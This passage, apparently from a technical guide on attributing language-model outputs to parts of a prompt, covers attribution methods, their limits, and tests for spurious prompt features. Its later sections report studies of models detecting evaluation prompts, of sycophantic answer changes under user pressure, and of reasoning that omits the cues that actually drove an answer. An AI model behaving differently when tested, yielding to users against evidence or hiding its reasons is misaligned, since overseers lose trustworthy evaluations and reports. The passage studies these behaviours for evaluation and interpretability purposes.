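Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement between attribution methods directly. They applied six methods to a classifier of news sentences and compared the top 11 words from each, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared in both lists at the same rank.

That measure exaggerates the problem. If two lists contain the same 11 words but one is shifted by one place, no word has the same rank in both. With about 44 words to choose from, two random rankings would match at only about 2% of positions. Counting the words the lists share is more informative. Gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with the 25% we'd expect by chance.

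Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a gradient norm and a leave-one-out score, for example, measure the effects of different changes. Methods that agree may share the same mistakes. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed closely on data about criminal defendants, but both multiply gradients by the input. If two methods disagree about a sentence in the input, it is better to delete that sentence and measure the effect than to choose between the methods.

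### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Tests like these measure how well a method did on the examples we tried. A guarantee that the method also works on other models would be more useful, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the best-known methods can't provide one for a common kind of question.

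Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and we want to explain its output at $x = 1$ relative to a baseline of 0. Two possible models are

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

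Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between 0 and 1. For $f$ the slope is always 1. For $g$ it is 3 for half the path and −1 for the other half, so the average is also 1. When a function has only one input, the Shapley value of that input is the total change in the output, which is 1 for both functions. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases $f$ and decreases $g$. The attributions don't show this difference, but the gradients at $x = 1$ do, since they are 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

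The theorem generalises this example under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference from the baseline.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline isn't confined to the neighbourhood we are asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of two ways near the input and can bend freely elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

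Suppose we use the scores to decide between the two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The function $g$ has only one bend, although *Sum-of-Parts* describes the theorem as an unsurprising result about highly complex models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with random $a$. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

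These are statements about what could happen, so the researchers also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

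The theorem applies only to complete attributions, so it doesn't cover gradients, leave-one-out scores or ContextCite's weights, though this doesn't make them reliable. Nguyen notes that it also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on mixture-of-experts models, because the scores there don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline.

The proof also assumes that inputs can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a sentence can only be present or absent. The same kind of ambiguity still arises with sentences. In the train example, the two sentences had the same Shapley values whether either one alone was enough or the model needed both.

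The theorem also leaves open the most direct test of whether an output is sensitive to an input, which is to change the input and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying $n$ random values and checking whether any of them changes the output noticeably. If the model is sensitive and each try has at least a 10% chance of revealing it, 22 tries will reveal it with a probability of at least $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. The number of tries needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together. One of their examples, with ten inputs, takes about 20,000 runs.

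### A minimum set of checks

The following checks are for a single attribution that someone plans to act on. They take a little over 100 forward passes, plus a second attribution. Checking the method itself on random weights takes more work, but we need to do it only once for each model.

1. Compare the target's log-probability with the full prompt and with all the sources removed. If the difference is small, the prompt has little effect overall and the ranking probably means little.
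2. Remove the highest-scoring sources together, then remove 50 random sets with the same number of sources and about the same length. Report how many of the random sets caused a smaller fall.
3. Repeat the comparison with another kind of removal, preferably one that the attribution method doesn't use. If the results differ a lot, report both.
4. Keep only the highest-scoring sources and check whether the target is still likely. If it is, but removing those sources had little effect, look for duplicates.
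5. Run a method from another family, such as a gradient method alongside ContextCite. Delete any source that only one of them ranks near the top.
6. Randomise the model's last layers and recompute the map. If the ranking stays nearly the same, choose another method.
7. Before telling anyone that changing a sentence would change the answer, change the sentence and generate the answer again.

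## Finding out whether a model relies on spurious parts of a prompt

A part of a prompt is spurious if it changes the output but should not affect the answer. Attribution can show that a model used a candidate's name when it decided whom to interview, but whether the name should have mattered depends on the task. A name is irrelevant to a hiring decision but essential to the question of who wrote a novel. Similarly, a user's opinion shouldn't change the answer to a sum, but it should affect which restaurant a model recommends.

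The person responsible for the task has to decide what counts as spurious, and it is best to do so before looking at any scores, because people can usually think of a reason why a highlighted phrase might be relevant. A useful test is whether changing only that feature would change the correct answer. Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, the layout of the prompt or a remark about the weather almost never would.

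### How sensitive models are

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested how accuracy changes when only a prompt's layout changes, such as the separator after a word like "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization or the list numbering. Across 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across 320 layouts. The gaps persisted with larger models and more worked examples, and a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

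Part of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options and ignores the model's written reply. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the replies were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

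Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found a similar problem when prompts asked for answers in five formats. Accuracy varied by an average of 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. When the prompt asked for strict JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put a code marker before the JSON, and the scoring program could read only 3% of its replies. This is a real problem for anyone who runs such a system, but the solution is to change the program that reads the answers.

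A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. Using human annotators, Hua and colleagues found that the template affected whether Gemma 2 was right on 14% of 50 science questions, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that helps with one question often hurts with another, so we can learn little about a phrasing's general effect from an attribution for a single prompt.

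Some layout changes still matter a lot, at least for small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the instruction away from the text the model had to classify. Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost 6 to 47 points on news topics and film reviews, but the same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks. Model size didn't reliably predict robustness. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct value 37% to 38% of the time under all four prompt formats, although its average error varied more.

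Option order affects newer models too. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of multiple-choice questions and counted how often the chosen answer changed at least once:

| Model | MMLU (57 academic subjects) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 30% |

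All four models changed their answers more often on MMLU, where they also made more mistakes. Order probably has more influence when a model doesn't know the answer.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured a similar pattern with stated opinions in 11 frontier models. Each model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, then answered again after a user fairly confidently expressed the opposite view. They compared this with a control that omitted only the user's opinion. The opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5 but raised the share of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet 5. Across ten of the models, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided.

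A model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. The models' ranking when the user questioned the verdict without proposing a different one was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user stated an opinion. These were moral questions, so one could argue that another person's view is relevant evidence, which is harder to argue for arithmetic.

Studies differ on how much irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a misleading but irrelevant passage lowered the accuracy of 38 models on economics problems by 11 to 14 points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as the others. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models still solved four-step logic puzzles with 32 irrelevant rules added, and several made no mistakes with 128. The kind of text may explain part of the difference, since *Lost in the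 Noise* (2026) reports that distractors lower accuracy more when they resemble the question.

Typing errors can make even strong models less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues misspelt 10% of the words in prompts from four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 9 points, or by 15 with reasoning switched on. Filler words such as "um" barely affected the open models they tested.

These effects differ so much between models, tasks and features that we have to measure them in each system.

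### From a suspicious score to a test

Suppose a prompt contains a passage, a question with the options A and B, and the user's remark "I'm fairly sure it's B." The passage supports A, but the model answers B. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Attribute one output.** We use the log-odds of B as the score and delete one sentence at a time. The log-odds are 2.1 with the remark and −0.4 without it, so the remark scores 2.5 and raises the probability of B from 40% to 89%. Deleting a neutral sentence, "I have to hand this in tomorrow", changes the log-odds by only 0.1.
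2. **Repeat over many prompts.** We include prompts that the model answered correctly and prompts in which the user favours A. Otherwise we would be studying only the cases that made us suspicious.
3. **Group the scores by kind of feature.** The groups might be the user's opinion, the passage, the question, the options and the layout. The words of the remark will differ between prompts, but the group stays the same.
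4. **State a hypothesis.** For example, a stated opinion raises the log-odds of whichever option it names by at least 1.
5. **Edit only that feature.** We take new prompts, because the old ones suggested the hypothesis, and change "B" to "A" in the remark.
6. **Compare with control edits.** We make a similar change that shouldn't matter and measure its effect in the same way.

In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to carry out the first three steps on prompts that ask a model to write optimisation algorithms. They averaged each prompt token's score over the tokens of the generated code and grouped the results by part of the prompt. The example code and its accompanying instructions had the largest influence. They then gave models better example algorithms, and the resulting method had the best average rank in five of six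 comparisons with more elaborate methods.

A good control edit shares everything with the main edit except the suspected feature:

| Suspected feature | Edit | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Make it favour the other option | Reword it but keep the option |
| Name | Use a name associated with another group | Use another name associated with the same group |
| Option order | Rotate the options | Run the original order again |
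| Irrelevant sentence | Delete it | Delete another irrelevant sentence of similar length |
| Typing errors | Misspell some words | Add neutral words until the prompt is equally long in tokens |

If $f$ is the log-odds of the answer, the effect of the main edit on prompt $j$ is $f(x_j) - f(x_j^{\text{edit}})$, and the control has an effect of the same form. When we subtract the second from the first, the original prompt cancels out:

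$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[f(x_j^{\text{control}}) - f(x_j^{\text{edit}})\big]$$

If deleting the neutral sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.1 to 2.0, this prompt contributes 2.0 − (−0.4) = 2.4 to the sum. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 2 across them, the average has a standard error of 0.2. Control edits can raise or lower the log-odds and cancel out on average, so reporting the typical size of their effects also helps.

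The log-odds are more informative than the share of answers that change, because a model that changes fewer answers may have been more certain at the start. The remark about B changes the answer in our example because A leads by only 0.4 without it. If A led by 4, the same shift of 2.5 would raise the probability of B from 2% to 18%, and the model would still answer A. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts questions into five groups by the size of the lead and compares suggestions within each group.

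When we have to compare newly generated answers instead of log-odds, we need the control because answers also change by chance. Huang and Zhang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in some conditions when the user simply asked again.

A control can also weaken an apparently clear result. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 mathematical word problems, and its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 64.2% when they replaced some letters with those on neighbouring keys. But adding neutral words to make the prompt equally long lowered accuracy to 66.2%, which accounted for more than half of the loss and left a difference of only ten questions. When they swapped adjacent letters instead, accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with the neutral words. Their larger experiments are stronger evidence than this comparison that typing errors do harm.

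It is also easy to test too many features. If we test 20 irrelevant ones and accept any result with a p-value below 0.05, we should expect about one false positive.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers have tested whether attributions can uncover spurious features by training models to rely on known ones. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added artificial tokens to the training texts so that, for example, a single token or the order of two tokens determined the label. After confirming that the models had learned these shortcuts, they checked whether each attribution method ranked the added tokens at the top.

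The results depended on the model, the dataset and the kind of shortcut. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even when the shortcut was a single token. Details such as how a method reduces a gradient vector to one number made a large difference. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

This test is easier than most real cases, because the researchers knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models, some of them on X-rays, to rely on spurious signals such as a small text tag or a blurred background. The attribution methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to check for, especially when the signal was hard to see, like the blur. The attribution maps also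 sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal when it didn't.

A text tag in an image resembles an odd word in a prompt, which a person could notice on a map. A blur is more like a formal tone or an unusual length, which is a property of the whole input. The experiments didn't cover language models, but they suggest attribution works better for testing a list of suspected features than for finding unexpected ones. The list might include names, opinions and option order even if no map has highlighted them.

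### What token scores leave out

A model can rely on a feature that has a small attribution score. A hint can score near zero because the prompt repeats it or because it influenced the answer through the model's written reasoning. The impossibility theorem also rules out a general guarantee that a feature with a small Shapley value or Integrated Gradients score is unused.

A small effect can also matter when it is always in the same direction. Suppose a model screens 10,000 job applications, and a certain kind of name lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.2. The name wouldn't look important in any single attribution map. But if the applicants' log-odds are spread evenly between −4 and 4, giving all of them such a name would move 2.5% of them below zero, and 250 people would lose an interview. We can detect such an effect by making the same edit to many applications and averaging the change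 in log-odds.

Other features don't belong to any single token. Suppose a model grades essays and favors long ones, so that each sentence raises the log-odds of a pass by 0.05, whatever it contains. Each sentence's score is then half the size of the effect we treated as negligible in the hint example, but 40 sentences together raise the log-odds by 2. To detect this reliance on length, we would have to add sentences that contribute nothing to the essay and see whether the grade improves.

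An attribution map can also miss a model's reliance on the order of the answer options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked Phi-3 Mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. The model correctly answered A. When the options were rotated, it still answered A in all three rotations, where A was wrong. A map of the original answer that highlighted "radiator" and "heat" would have looked reassuring despite this.

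The content still had some influence, since "heat" kept a probability of 32% to 44% in the other positions, but the first position added enough to outweigh it. Rotating the options separates these two effects, while deleting words one at a time wouldn't, because each deletion leaves the remaining options in the same order.

An attribution map also can't highlight something that is absent from the prompt. If a model gives worse answers when the prompt lacks a greeting, no token can receive the negative score. We can only discover this effect by adding a greeting.

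### Which words make a prompt look like a test

Some language models can detect when they are being evaluated. This could make safety tests misleading if the models behave differently in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used attribution to find the words that small models associate with tests.

In one experiment, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium had to label each of 300 prompts "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Another model had written the prompts, some in the style of an exam and some in the style of a real request. An exam prompt might ask for the probability of drawing a heart from a pack of cards and list four options in brackets. The matching request comes from someone who is adding this exercise to a tutoring app and wants to check the solution.

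The score function was the difference between the logits of these two words, so the attribution was contrastive. Singh and Chaudhary ran Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of zeros. They counted only the tokens of the prompt under examination and left out the labelling instructions. They then combined each token's scores across the dataset and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

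In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal. These were mainly multiple-choice option markers and phrases typical of exams. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that smaller models match a few surface patterns, while larger ones use more of the context, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend with size. A signal concentrated in a few tokens doesn't by itself show that a model relies on format, because those tokens could be content words.

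To confirm the findings, they collected the tokens that pushed towards "Evaluation" and those that pushed towards "Deployment", and gave these lists to a language model that rewrote 200 prompts. The rewriting had to preserve the code, data and mathematics but make the prompt sound like a real request. These are the shares of prompts whose label changed from "Evaluation" to "Deployment":

| Model | Labels changed by rewriting |
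|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% |

The wording of a prompt clearly affects how these models label it. But the rewriting changed many features at once. The editor removed exam phrases, replaced artificial names, sometimes dropped the multiple-choice format and invented a workplace setting. It was also told to imitate real use, so it might have changed many labels without the attributions. Giving the editor lists of randomly chosen tokens instead would show how much the attributions contributed.

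A narrower edit would test the hypothesis better. We could make two versions of the message about the tutoring app, one with only the four options in brackets added and one with the same four numbers added in a sentence. If the label changed only in the first version, we would know that the option format caused the change.

The labels also don't show that the models would notice a safety test unprompted or behave differently in one, because the models labelled prompts on request. Singh and Chaudhary studied only fairly small models and say that their results may not hold for frontier models.

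### Choosing test edits with attributions

Attribution can also save effort by suggesting which words to edit. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested this on small classifiers of film reviews, news and software issues. They ranked the words with several attribution methods and found that leave-one-out, which they call occlusion, worked best. A language model then removed the top word or weakened it, for example by changing "superb" to "good". An edit counted as a verified failure if it changed the classifier's label and automatic checks found that the text still read naturally and meant much the same.

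Without those checks, the results would have been badly misleading, because most of the apparent failures came from edits that had damaged the text or its meaning. Simply deleting the top word changed 17.6% of one classifier's labels on film reviews, but only 1.7% of the edits both changed the label and passed the checks.

Chen and Besenk report 2.30 times as many verified failures from attribution-guided edits as from simpler ones. That figure combines two changes, since the guided edits also used a language model to rewrite the text. The separate comparisons suggest that rewriting mattered much more:

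| Comparison | Verified failures, first method | Verified failures, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model rewriting or plain deletion | 4.27% | 1.48% |
| Rewriting the top word or a random word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Inserting misleading words with or without attribution | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Choosing the word by attribution rather than at random gave a small but statistically reliable advantage when the edit weakened an existing word, and no clear advantage when the edit inserted a new one. If each edit takes little time, testing random words is nearly as productive. Attribution is more useful when someone has to check every edit by hand.

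The failures still revealed some shortcuts. In one case, removing "(AFP)", the abbreviation of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the classifier's topic label. The agency reports on many topics, so its abbreviation shouldn't determine the label. In other cases, removing the word "bug" from a software issue changed its label even though the rest described an error. I think this is less clearly spurious, because someone who writes "bug" is usually reporting one. The problem is that the classifier didn't use the other evidence.

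### Asking the model for its reasons

A model may not mention the part of the prompt that influenced its answer, so asking it is not a reliable test, though it would be much easier. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested models' explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cue, and accuracy fell by up to 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

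Models trained to reason at length do better, but they still don't mention most of the cues that change their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

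More recent models differ in what they write when a user disputes their answers. In Huang and Zhang's 2026 experiments with arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected its mistakes. Another abandoned correct answers without writing any calculation, so its text gave readers no reason they could check.

Singh and Chaudhary also asked their models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. For the three smallest models, at least 90% of the explanations cited the format or artificial-looking details, which fits the concentrated map for Phi-3 Mini. This agreement between stated reasons and attributions mildly supports both, but a model could also give such an explanation because it is a plausible thing to write about an exam question.

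A cue mentioned in a model's explanation is worth testing, but a cue's absence from the explanation is poor evidence that it had no effect. Turpin et al. and Chen et al. had to also run the models without the cues to tell that the explanations were incomplete.
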